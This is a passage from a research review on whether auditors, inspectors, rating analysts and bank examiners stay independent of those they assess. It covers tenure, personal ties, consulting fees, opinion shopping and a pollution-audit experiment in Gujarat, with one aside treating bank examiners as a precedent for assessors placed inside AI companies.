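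Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, linked 4,767 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device factories to 2,863 recalls between 2000 and 2006. When investigators visited a plant for the first time, their verdict strongly predicted later recalls. On return visits it was "not nearly as predictive", Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma. The risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits by the same investigator, whatever that investigator concluded. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* puts the increase after a third inspection at 57%.

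FDA investigators work for the government, and the plants they inspect can't hire or dismiss them. Their judgment still seems to have become less informative when they inspected the same plant repeatedly, so familiarity can apparently weaken an inspection even when inspectors have no client to lose.

The size of the effect is less certain. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* shows that a third of the inspections were repeat visits, but only 285 were an investigator's third or later visit to the same plant. The FDA may also have sent investigators back to plants that already had problems. That would explain the higher risk of recalls better than it explains why the verdicts lost their value. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, says that rotating investigators could prevent 100 recalls a year, or 20%, but this is an extrapolation from past inspections, not the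 result of a trial.

### Old errors, new errors and the next auditor

Researchers usually reconcile these findings by saying that auditors spend the first few years learning and become lenient later. There is good evidence for the early learning period, at least when a company changes audit firms. A new partner at the same firm inherits the files and most of the team, and can shadow the predecessor, which is probably why Gipper and colleagues found so little damage when only the partner changed.

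It is doubtful that leniency begins only after auditors have stopped learning. Factory auditors reported fewer problems as soon as they returned to a factory, and Singer and Zhang found that misstatements lasted longer as tenure grew during the first decade, when auditors should still have been learning. Learning and leniency probably overlap from early on, and which one a researcher sees depends on the kind of error.

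A new auditor is more likely to miss an error that an auditor who knows the client would have prevented, because it does not know where the client's accounts tend to go wrong. But it has less trouble recognising an existing error, because it never approved the error and has no earlier decision to defend, unlike the auditor in Moore and colleagues' four-year story. This would explain how changing firms can lead to more inspection findings in the first year and also end old misstatements sooner.

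Expecting a successor also seems to change how auditors behave. In Italy, auditors became more cautious as they approached their nine-year limit, and in China, partners made more corrections in their final year. An auditor that knows someone else will soon review its work has a reason to fix problems that person might find.

Italian audit firms had another reason to be strict with a client they would soon have to give up. In DeAngelo's terms, they had little future profit to lose by annoying it. The Chinese evidence is less affected by this motive because only the partner had to leave, and the audit firm could keep the client and its fees. Corrections still increased. However, the partner did lose a personal stake in the client, so fear of the successor may not fully explain the increase.

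A successor from the same firm can still be a threat when errors are corrected before the accounts are published, as they were in China, because fixing them then does the firm little harm. Restating earlier years is far more embarrassing, and exposing a colleague's mistake in public could bring a lawsuit against both partners. A successor from the same firm therefore has more reason to stay quiet about past errors than one from a rival firm.

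## Do personal ties and job moves bias auditors?

An auditor can have ties to a client before the first audit begins. The client's finance chief may be an old classmate or former colleague, or may run a department the auditor hopes to join. Rotating auditors does not reliably remove such ties, because the next auditor may have some too.

### Auditors and clients from the same university

China is a good place to study social ties because individual auditors sign audit reports there and researchers can look up where they studied. Guan, Su and colleagues compared auditors who had attended the same university as a client's executives with auditors who had not (*Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?*, 2016). The connected auditors were more likely to give a favourable opinion, especially if the client was in financial distress. Their clients also had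 higher unexplained accruals and more often had to restate their profits downward.

Accounts needed more restatements later when the auditor knew the executives, which suggests that the favourable opinions reflected bias rather than better knowledge. An auditor who knows the executives might have good reasons to trust their figures, and might rightly hold back a warning that a stranger would have issued, but the accounts should then have needed fewer corrections.

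Ties to the audit committee could be more useful, because the committee is supposed to support the auditor against management. A friend on the committee might share information and take the auditor's side in a dispute. In *Do social ties between external auditors and audit committee members affect audit quality?*, He, Pittman and colleagues tested this on 6,998 yearly observations of listed Chinese companies from 2004 to 2010. In about 18% of the observations, a committee member had attended the same college as one of the auditors who signed the report.

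These auditors had 0.665 times the odds of issuing a modified opinion (one that is not entirely clean), and their clients had 1.357 times the odds of later correcting the accounts. At the sample's average rates, a shared college would be associated with modified opinions in about 5.5% of cases instead of 8%, and corrections in about 14% instead of 11%. Regulators were also more likely to punish these companies for misreporting. The draft found no consistent link with unexplained accruals.

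School ties form long before an audit, so a lenient audit cannot have created them, but a company that wanted leniency could still have looked for a connected auditor. He et al. think this is unlikely to explain their results, because companies choose an audit firm and not the individuals who do the work. Evidence that some Chinese companies got their old partner back after a compulsory break somewhat weakens this argument, since it suggests that companies may sometimes influence who audits them.

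The two studies' results also differ on ties to executives. In the draft by He and colleagues, ties to the chief executive or chair had no significant effect on opinions once the model included ties to the committee. Only about 1.2% of the observations had such a tie, so the test was weak. But ties to other top managers were more common, at 9.3%, and also had no detectable effect.

The published version by He and colleagues counts ties between professors and former students and ties through a past employer, as well as shared colleges, and reaches the same overall conclusion. Sieh and Huang report in *The Social Ties Factor on Audit Quality* that the harm was greater when the connected auditor was the senior member of the team, and smaller at well-governed companies. CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing* adds that school ties did less damage when the audit firm was large or based far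 from the client. The result for large firms fits the economists' view, because large firms have more reputation to lose.

In both studies, connected auditors also earned higher fees. The researchers suspect that clients were returning a favour, which would make it hard to separate friendship from self-interest.

Personal ties may do less harm to audits outside China. He et al. chose to study China partly because personal connections, or *guanxi*, matter a great deal in business there, which makes an effect easier to detect. They cite a Korean study by Kwon and Yi that found higher-quality accruals where the auditor and the chief executive had social ties.

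### Taking the client's side

An auditor may also come to identify with a client, feeling that its successes and failures are partly their own. *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (Bamber and Iyer, 2007) measured this attachment in 252 practising auditors. Those who identified more with a client were more likely to give in to its preferred position. Auditors with more experience, and those who identified strongly with their profession, were less likely to give in. *Auditors' identification with their clients* (Svanberg and Öhman, 2015) found the same link between identifying with a client and giving in among 141 Swedish auditors at firms outside the Big Four.

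Both studies relied on auditors' own answers at one point in time, so they can't show whether attachment leads auditors to agree with a client or the reverse.

In *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience on Auditor Judgments*, Bauer (2015) ran two experiments with auditors who had no history with the client. Auditors who shared the client's values were still more likely to accept its preferred accounting, unless something had first reminded them of their professional identity. Such a reminder also made them more sceptical. Bauer suggests these reminders as a cheaper alternative to rotation, which cannot prevent an attachment that forms in the first weeks. It is much less clear whether a reminder would still work months into an audit, with a fee at stake.

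### Former auditors on the client's staff

Companies often hire people from the firm that audits them. *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) examines American companies in 1998 and 1999 that had a former partner of their current auditor as an officer or director. These companies had larger unexplained accruals than other companies, including those with similar financial performance. More of them than expected just met analysts' profit forecasts, and fewer than expected just missed them.

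*Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms* (Lennox, 2005) found that companies were more likely to receive a clean opinion if an executive had once worked for their audit firm. This was true both when the executive had left the auditor to join its client (71.3% of these cases) and when the company had hired an executive's former firm as its auditor.

The executives in the second group had left the audit firm before it took on the company, so they could not have earned their jobs by going easy on the company's accounts. Trust between former colleagues is a more likely explanation, though former auditors may also keep better accounts. The accruals that Menon and Williams found count against the idea that they keep better accounts, but accruals are a noisy measure.

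A former auditor can also defeat an audit without leniency from old colleagues. Bird, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *That's What Friends Are For*, mention the American drugstore chain Phar-Mor, whose senior managers had worked at the audit firm Coopers & Lybrand. The managers knew what the firm's auditors would look for and hid a fraud from them.

Bird and colleagues' main finding is more favourable to such hires. They used profiles on professional networking sites to trace the careers of more than 63,000 accounting employees at large and mid-sized American companies who had once worked for an audit firm. They calculated what share of each company's former auditors came from its current auditor. The chance of a misstatement, which averaged 16.7%, was 5.5 percentage points lower where that share was one standard deviation higher.

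Companies that hire from their current audit firm tend to have better accounts, and the benefit seems to come from the tie to that firm. Auditors might instead prefer to take jobs at clients whose accounts they know to be sound, which would produce the same pattern. To check, Bird and colleagues looked at companies that changed auditors and found that staff from the old audit firm no longer predicted better accounts after the change.

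The benefit was clearest among former auditors in junior roles. They know what the auditors need and can help them get it, but they have little to gain from a misstatement and little power to get one accepted. In upper management, the share of former auditors was not clearly linked to misstatements. A tie to someone who can supply information but cannot pressure the auditors may well improve an audit.

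Something similar may be true of audit committees, which oversee the accounts but do not prepare them. *Affiliated Former Partners on the Audit Committee*, a study in an American Accounting Association journal, describes an advantage in having a committee member who knows the audit firm well.

In their review, Bird and colleagues find that studies of executives hired straight from the auditor mostly detect no effect on accruals. Cooling-off rules are meant to delay these moves. If friendship with old colleagues were the main problem, bias should be greatest for the newest hires. Perhaps everyone is more careful when the move is recent and obvious, or perhaps the effect of a single hire is too small to show up in accruals.

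### Rating a future employer

Studies of former auditors mostly examine audits done after the person has moved to the client, so they cannot show whether that person went easy on the client beforehand in the hope of a job. Credit rating provides better evidence. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, the borrower usually pays for the rating, and analysts often leave for companies they have rated.

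Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied credit rating analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before switching jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, but there was no sign that they inflated ratings of the other companies they covered. A generally lenient analyst would have inflated them all, so this is strong evidence that the future job was the reason.

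Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's. Between 2000 and 2009, they issued 24,406 ratings of securities backed by pools of loans and similar assets. Kempf judged each rating by how much Moody's later changed it. A separate team made those changes, so the original analyst could not protect a bad rating. About 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank that arranged deals rated by Moody's.

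Analysts whose accuracy was one standard deviation above that of colleagues rating similar securities were 78% more likely to get such a job. This could simply be because banks hire talented people. To test whether the prospect of a job also made analysts work harder, Kempf followed the same analysts as their chances of a move changed, for example when banks' demand for staff jumped. Their ratings became 38% to 44% more accurate when their chance of being hired rose by one standard deviation.

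But Kempf also found favouritism. Being optimistic about a particular bank's deals made an analyst more likely to get a job there, though general optimism did not help analysts get hired. In Kempf's 2016 draft, analysts who moved did worse than their colleagues at rating their future employers' securities during their last year at Moody's.

The two studies are therefore compatible. An analyst who wants to work for a bank, but does not know which, gains by becoming known for good judgment, while one who has a particular bank in mind can gain more by pleasing it. Future employers arranged fewer than 10% of the securities that these analysts rated, so the favours barely affected their average accuracy. If an analyst makes 20% smaller errors on 90 securities and 50% larger errors on the 10 from a future employer, the average error still falls by 13%, but anyone who relied on those 10 ratings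 is worse off.

Auditors are probably more like the analysts with one employer in mind, because a partner has few large clients and any of them could offer a job. Outsiders also find it harder to recognise a good auditor than a good analyst, whose ratings soon look right or wrong. But the client's managers, who may be the ones hiring, know how accommodating the auditor has been.

Kempf argues that a broad ban on job moves would give analysts less reason to do good work, and that a ban on joining companies they had recently rated would do less harm. Requiring auditors to wait a long time before joining a former client would likewise leave them free to use their skills elsewhere.

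### Examiners with a desk at the bank

Resident bank examiners are the closest financial precedent for assessors who work inside an AI company. Supervisors station them at the largest banks because a bank's risks can change within days and an annual visit would miss much of what managers discuss and decide.

A bank cannot choose its examiners, negotiate their pay or dismiss them. Banks fund some supervisory agencies through compulsory fees, but a bank cannot pay more to get a more lenient examiner. Examiners can demand internal documents, and their agency can order a bank to change its conduct. A private auditor can resign or refuse to sign an opinion, but cannot force the client to do anything. Auditors publish their opinions, but supervisors keep most of their findings confidential, so outsiders have little chance of noticing a lenient examiner.

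A review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York suggests that examiners can be biased even when they don't depend on a client's money. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the bank commissioned David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to review its supervision. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) quotes his finding that a number of people believed supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks", and had therefore been less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. One supervisor told the review, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in". Capture means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. Beim said senior officers asked him to remove the remark, and he refused.

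The review also suggests that this happened because resident examiners relied on good relationships with bankers to do their jobs and often thought that avoiding confrontation would help, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. An examiner has the right to ask for a document but must first know that it exists, and a friendly banker may mention it. Even an examiner with a secure salary therefore risks losing this kind of help by being harsh.

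These were the opinions of staff looking back on a disaster, and they do not measure how many problems the examiners missed. Examiners working from their own offices might have offended fewer bankers, but they might also have learned less.

In September 2014, news organisations published recordings that Carmen Segarra had secretly made while she was a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften her finding that the bank lacked a proper conflict-of-interest policy, and had dismissed her for refusing. The New York Fed rejected the allegations and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. Its president, William Dudley, appeared before U.S. senators that November, and *Senate Hearing 113-570* also lists Beim as a witness.

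Segarra was in a dispute with her former employer, and her case concerns one team at one bank. But if her account is right, the pressure came from inside the supervisory agency, and she had worked there for only a few months, so moving examiners between banks more often would not have helped her.

The hope of a job at a bank does not seem to explain examiners' deference. Kempf's 2016 draft cites three studies of financial regulators in which leniency was associated with worse prospects of a job in finance. It also cites Shive and Forster's finding that financial firms took significantly less risk after hiring former regulators. Examiners' need for bankers' cooperation is a more plausible cause. It would affect a newly rotated examiner at least as much as a long-serving one, because a newcomer knows less about where to look.

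## Do fees and consulting work change what auditors report?

Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000. About $25 million of that was for the audit and about $27 million was for other work, according to the U.S. Senate subcommittee that investigated Enron's board after the company collapsed. Andersen also did much of Enron's internal auditing, the checks that a company normally runs on itself. Enron called the combination an "integrated audit", and most of its directors thought it was a good thing.

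Some of the consulting concerned the deals that helped bring Enron down. Its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships that traded with Enron and made its profits look higher and its debts lower. Andersen charged $5.7 million, on top of its audit fees, for advice on these and similar deals, and then audited the results. In October 2001, Andersen decided that the accounting it had recommended for one group of deals, the Raptors, broke the rules. The correction cut Enron's reported shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

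Andersen's staff had doubts well before then. The subcommittee found that they expressed many misgivings internally but went along with Enron's accounting and never told the board. In March 2001, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the audit because Enron asked it to. In DeAngelo's terms, Andersen failed more at reporting problems than at detecting them.

The board's audit committee did little to find out. None of the members the subcommittee interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen. When a senator asked the committee's longtime chairman whether he had known an auditor to admit being too close to management, he said no and added that auditors "would not last very long if they did that."

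An inquiry for Enron's board concluded that the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed in its professional duties. Andersen replied that the board was trying to shift the blame (CNN Money, *Enron scathed in report*, 2002). The criminal case against Andersen concerned the destruction of documents, so it did not settle whether fees had biased the audit. Andersen was convicted and gave up its American licences, but the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction (The Washington Times, *Arthur Andersen*).

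Enron fits the theory that fees make auditors lenient, but people studied it closely because it ended badly. They gave less attention to companies that bought just as much consulting and kept sound accounts. Enron's audit also combined several threats to the auditor's independence. Even if Andersen had sold Enron no consulting, it would still have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose. Researchers have to compare many companies to separate the effects of consulting from those of having a large client.

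### How consulting could help or harm

*The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) gives reasons why consulting for an audit client could lower or raise audit quality. Consulting tends to be more profitable than auditing, so a client that buys both is more valuable to the firm. A consulting contract can also be a legal way to reward an auditor for leniency. But consultants learn about a client's business and controls, and that knowledge can help the firm's auditors find errors.

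Consulting's effects on detection and reporting can cancel out. Suppose consulting raises an auditor's chance of detecting a breach from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowers its chance of reporting what it finds from 0.9 to 0.8. Audit quality, the chance that the auditor both detects and reports a breach, is 0.72 before and after. A researcher who measured it perfectly would find no change, even though the auditor had become less independent.

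### The dispute over managed profits

In 2001, American companies began disclosing what they paid their auditors for non-audit work. Using these disclosures, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* that companies with higher non-audit fees had larger unexplained accruals and were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts. Companies with higher audit fees showed fewer of these signs of managed earnings.

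Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, challenged this. Companies that are growing fast or doing badly may have unusual accruals and also need more consulting, so Ashbaugh and colleagues adjusted accruals for the company's performance. Their results differed from those of Frankel and colleagues, and they also found no significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts. According to the review by Quick and colleagues, higher non-audit fees still went with larger accruals measured by size alone, but not with accruals that raised profits, which are the kind a manager usually needs to flatter the accounts.

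Results can also depend on how a study measures fees. Many studies use non-audit fees as a share of the client's total fees to the firm. On that measure, Enron scores 52%, while a small company that pays $50,000 for its audit and $100,000 for consulting scores 67%. Yet Andersen had far more to lose by upsetting Enron than such a small client. Quick and colleagues list two American studies in which non-audit fees were linked to accruals when measured by this ratio, but not when measured in other ways.

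Studies of going-concern opinions, in which auditors warn that a company may not survive, avoid the problem of modelling accruals. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no link between these warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* (Geiger and Rama, 2003) also found no link with non-audit fees, but found that struggling manufacturers that paid more for their audits were more likely to receive a warning. Those companies may have needed more audit work because they were in worse trouble.

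Companies that later went bankrupt provide a clearer test, because a warning would have been right. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* (Read, 2015) studied 203 American bankruptcies from 2002 to 2013 and again found no significant link between fees and warnings issued before the bankruptcy.

Quick and colleagues list 19 studies of non-audit fees and going-concern opinions. Ten found no link, and four found fewer going-concern warnings at clients that paid higher non-audit fees. In the other five, the result depended on factors such as the type of service, the period or the auditor's expertise. The rest of their review, which covers 124 publications, is similarly mixed. Most studies from the United States, Australia and New Zealand found no significant effect on actual audit quality, while most British studies found worse audits where non-audit fees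 were higher.

Quick and colleagues suspect that the true effect is even weaker than published results suggest, because journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. But poor measures of audit quality can also hide a real effect. *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality* (Biswas, Griffin and Lont, 2025) grouped companies to reduce measurement error and found that higher non-audit fees reduced the share receiving going-concern opinions around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Later trends in these opinions and in restatements suggested that audits had improved.

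A 2014 study by Causholli, Chambers and Payne, which Quick and colleagues include, looked at consulting that clients would buy in the future. An auditor cannot learn anything useful for this year's audit from next year's consulting, but the hope of selling it can make the auditor more lenient. Clients that went on to pay higher consulting fees showed more signs of managed earnings before Sarbanes-Oxley, but not afterwards. This is some of the better evidence that consulting once biased auditors. However, the study found no link between future fees and going-concern opinions or restatements. Growth could also explain the result, since a growing company might have both unusual accounts and a growing need for consultants.

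### The type of service

*Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that restated their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not. It used detailed data on the services companies had bought from their auditors, some of which Sarbanes-Oxley later banned.

| Service bought from the auditor | Link with restatements | Sarbanes-Oxley |
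| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing financial information systems | No significant increase | Banned |
| Internal audit | No significant increase | Banned |
| Tax | Fewer restatements | Allowed |
| Unspecified services | Some sign of more restatements | Depended on the service |

The law banned two services that Kinney and colleagues could not link to worse accounts. The result for internal audit, one of the two, is surprising after Enron, but Quick and colleagues cite a later study by Prawitt and others that found a lower risk of misleading accounts when the auditor did this work. An "integrated audit" may well help an honest client but make a dishonest one harder to expose.

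Tax work might improve audits because it gives the auditor a second look at the company's profits. Companies that buy tax advice from their auditors may also be better run. A 2016 study by Clive Lennox, an accounting professor, of the PCAOB's restrictions on tax services is more useful because the regulator forced a change. Companies bought less tax work from their auditors, but Quick and colleagues report that misstatements did not become less common. The tax work is therefore unlikely to have done much harm, though the result does not suggest that it helped much either.

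Consulting can also harm audits by distracting the people in charge. Notre Dame Business' *Shifting Fees and Increasing Restatements* describes a study of 561 American audit offices from 2004 to 2013. When audit fees came under pressure, offices put more effort into selling other services, and more of their clients later restated their accounts. A related study found that audit quality fell once non-audit work made up about a quarter of an office's revenue from its audit clients (Mendoza College of Business' *Quality suffers for audit offices that emphasize non-audit services, study shows*).

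A cap on how much other work each audit client can buy addresses favouritism better than it addresses distraction. The EU limits such work to 70% of audit fees, so a client at the limit would pay about 41% of its total bill for it. Because the limit applies to each client separately, an office could keep every client within it and still neglect auditing. An office could also have a small consulting business that depended heavily on one audit client.

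### Consulting in a laboratory market

Companies choose how much consulting to buy, so differences in their audits may reflect the kind of company that buys a lot rather than the effect of the consulting. Kowaleski, Mayhew and Tegeler (2018), in *The Impact of Consulting Services on Audit Quality*, avoided this problem by running an experiment. Participants played managers, buyers or auditors. Managers produced and sold assets, and hired auditors to verify reports of what the assets were worth. Auditors did no consulting in one version, consulted for the managers they audited in another, and consulted only for other managers in a third.

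The third version tests a concern that remained after Sarbanes-Oxley, because the Big Four could still sell consulting to companies they did not audit. By the time of the experiment, non-audit services brought in 41% of their American revenue and audits brought in 34%. Kowaleski and colleagues explain that regulators worried consultants' habit of pleasing clients would spread to auditors.

A referee and an editor had approved the design and the planned analysis in advance, which left little room to search the data for a publishable result. The planned analysis showed no difference in audit quality between the three versions, but quality varied more when auditors did consulting. In an unplanned analysis, Kowaleski and colleagues found a possible reason. Auditors who did consulting cooperated more with managers, doing better audits for managers who wanted good audits and worse ones for managers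 who wanted bad ones.

If this is right, an average across all companies is a poor way to look for harm. Suppose an auditor who does no consulting verifies 60% of reports properly. With consulting, the auditor verifies 65% for the 80 managers in 100 who want a good audit and 40% for the 20 who do not. The average is still 60%, but audits are much weaker at the companies where investors need them most. Another experiment needs to confirm the result, because researchers who look for patterns they did not plan to test will sometimes find one by chance.

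### Clients an office cannot afford to lose

Even an auditor that sells no consulting may depend on a client's audit fee. A client that pays $2 million a year hardly matters to a firm with $5 billion in revenue, but it provides a fifth of the revenue of an office that earns $10 million. In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis therefore measured each client's size relative to the office that audited it.

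They found no sign that the Big Five favoured clients on which their offices depended. As well as receiving more going-concern opinions, larger clients had less freedom over their accruals. Francis (2000) sent these findings to the SEC while it was considering its consulting rules, and wrote that auditors were "tougher" on their offices' larger clients. (His professorship at the University of Missouri was named after KPMG.)

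The likely explanation is that an auditor has more to lose if a large client leaves, but also takes a greater risk by reporting on that client too leniently. If the client fails, more investors lose money and have reason to sue. This explanation depends on courts and regulators that can penalize auditors. The study also covers only the largest audit firms, which had the most to lose from a scandal, and client size is an imperfect measure of how much a client pays.

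Chen, Sun and Wu (2010), in *Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China*, studied whether individual auditors' dependence on a client affected their opinions, and whether this changed with legal risk. From 1995 to 2000, auditors were less likely to issue a modified opinion to a client that mattered more to them. From 2001 to 2004, after changes in law and regulation gave investors more protection, they were more likely to do so. An analysis of regulators' sanctions supported the result.

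A general crackdown would explain why auditors became stricter with all clients, but it less easily explains why they became strictest with the clients they most needed. The reversal fits the theory that auditors weigh a client's fees against the consequences of being caught. However, much else was changing in China at the time, possibly including important clients' accounts. Chen and colleagues also found that the relationship between a client's importance and the auditor's strictness differed between individual auditors and whole offices, so a firm could look independent of its clients even if some of its auditors were not.

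Published opinions may not show the whole problem. In *Client importance and audit quality*, Chen, Li and Chi used confidential records of the adjustments that Chinese auditors made to draft accounts. They concluded that partners did worse audits for clients that mattered more to them, although those clients may just have had better accounting staff who left fewer errors to correct.

### Shopping for an opinion

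A company that expects a bad opinion can look for an auditor that will give it a better one, which is known as opinion shopping. Many companies that change auditors after a bad opinion get another one, but this doesn't show that opinion shopping seldom works, because it leaves out what the old auditor would have reported. It also leaves out companies that shop by keeping their auditor because they expect a new one to be stricter.

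In *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (2000), Lennox estimated the missing opinions for British companies. His method has three steps:

1. Use companies' finances and previous opinions to model the chance of a bad opinion, allowing it to differ between companies that switch auditors and companies that stay.
2. Use the model to predict each company's chance of a bad opinion under both choices, including the one it did not make.
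3. Test whether companies tend to make the choice that gives them the lower chance.

Suppose two companies face these odds:

| | Chance of a bad opinion if it stays | Chance if it switches | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company A | 70% | 50% | Switches |
| Company B | 40% | 60% | Stays |

Each company made the choice that lowered its chance of a bad opinion. Their average chance is 45%, and it would have been 65% if each had done the opposite. A simple comparison would wrongly suggest that switching did not help, because the company that switched auditors is more likely to receive a bad opinion than the one that stayed, 50% against 40%. Lennox found the same pattern in Britain, where companies would have received bad opinions more often if they had made the opposite choice about switching. He concluded that opinion shopping succeeds.

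The accuracy of the predictions depends on the model. For example, a company might hire a new auditor as part of a rescue plan that also improves its prospects. If the model does not account for the plan, the better opinion will look like the result of opinion shopping.

Opinion shopping can also succeed without any auditor changing its judgment to please a client. If two impartial auditors read an unclear rule differently, a company can hire the more lenient one. Rules against consulting or large fees don't prevent this, because the company still has the power to choose its auditor. Cowle and Rowe found that audit offices grew more slowly after issuing adverse opinions, which suggests that American companies use this power too.

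### What investors think

Investors seem more worried about consulting fees than the evidence on actual audits justifies. Most of the studies that Quick and colleagues reviewed found that investors had less confidence in the audit when a company paid its auditor higher non-audit fees. For example, these companies' share prices often responded less to announced profits, as they would if investors trusted the figures less. In some studies, shareholders were also more likely to vote against the auditor, or investors demanded a higher return.

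The effect is not always large. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, Frankel and colleagues found that companies did worse on the stock market when they disclosed unexpectedly high non-audit fees, but regarded this as only "modest evidence" of investor concern. Ashbaugh and colleagues did not find this reaction. Chaney and Philipich studied the days after Andersen admitted shredding documents and found that its clients with high consulting fees did no worse than its other clients.

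Share prices are hard to interpret because they reflect much more than investors' views of the auditor. Investors may worry that a company buying a lot of advice has problems, without doubting its auditor. In several studies, their concern faded after Sarbanes-Oxley, and they often viewed tax services more favourably than other consulting. People who know less about accounting tend to see consulting as more harmful.

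Quick and colleagues conclude that bans on consulting can be justified to maintain confidence, but not to improve actual audit quality. They also suggest that regulators could instead educate and reassure the public. But most of the studies measure the combined effect of what auditors learn from consulting and what they are willing to report, so the case for reassurance is weaker than it looks. Investors who think consulting makes auditors less independent could be right even if it does not make the average audit worse.

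### What no fee comparison can measure

The evidence does not show that consulting generally corrupts audits. It also does not rule out harm in particular settings, such as the United States before Sarbanes-Oxley, or where clients want a weak audit or auditors face little risk of punishment.

But these studies compare clients that pay their auditors more with clients that pay them less, and in every case the client chose and paid the auditor. In the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, auditors working for a company approved its accounting more often than those working for an investor. If being hired by the client had that effect on every audit, and consulting added nothing, a study of consulting fees would find no bias.

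## What happens when someone else appoints or pays the auditor?

Researchers can measure how being hired by the client affects auditors only by studying audits in which someone else chooses or pays the auditor, and these are rare. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers and the regulator changed who chose and paid the auditor for a random half of the factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

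### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995, farmers sued Gujarat's government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The state's High Court responded by requiring highly polluting plants to have an outside audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. The report went to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 plants.

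The system had safeguards much like those for financial auditors. Auditors needed a new certificate from the board every two years and could lose it for filing false reports. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, compared with the EU's limit of ten years for financial audits.

Even so, the board, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the required measurements. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

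The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and ran through the audit years 2009 and 2010. A control group of 240 plants kept the existing system. For the other 233, the researchers and the board changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
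3. Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat measurements back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

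The researchers used the back-checks to measure true emissions. The colleges tested for the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants, without the auditors being warned of the possibility. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings in both groups with a second measurement.

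### Readings just under the limit

In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, where a plant passes without its reading seeming suspiciously low.

| | Existing system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
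| Auditors' particulate readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

Duflo and colleagues think auditors were making numbers up, since writing down a figure just under the limit costs less than measuring a very clean plant. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have cleaned up for the day, so an honest auditor might sometimes have measured less pollution than the back-check did, but that would not explain why auditors also missed many very low readings.

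The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it worked under the new rules, so better auditors moving to the reformed system cannot fully explain the drop.

This is strong evidence that the old arrangement as a whole produced false reports. It is weaker evidence for the theory of Bazerman, Moore and colleagues that honest auditors favour their clients without realising it, because an auditor who invents a reading knows it is false. The experiment also shows that rotation alone can achieve little, since the three-year limit was already in force when nearly a third of the readings were false.

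### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Almost all the improvement was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a change of that size is about 60 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit of 30, at plants whose waste water gets no further treatment.

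The effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, says that plants cut air and water pollution by 28%, which makes the result sound broader than it was.

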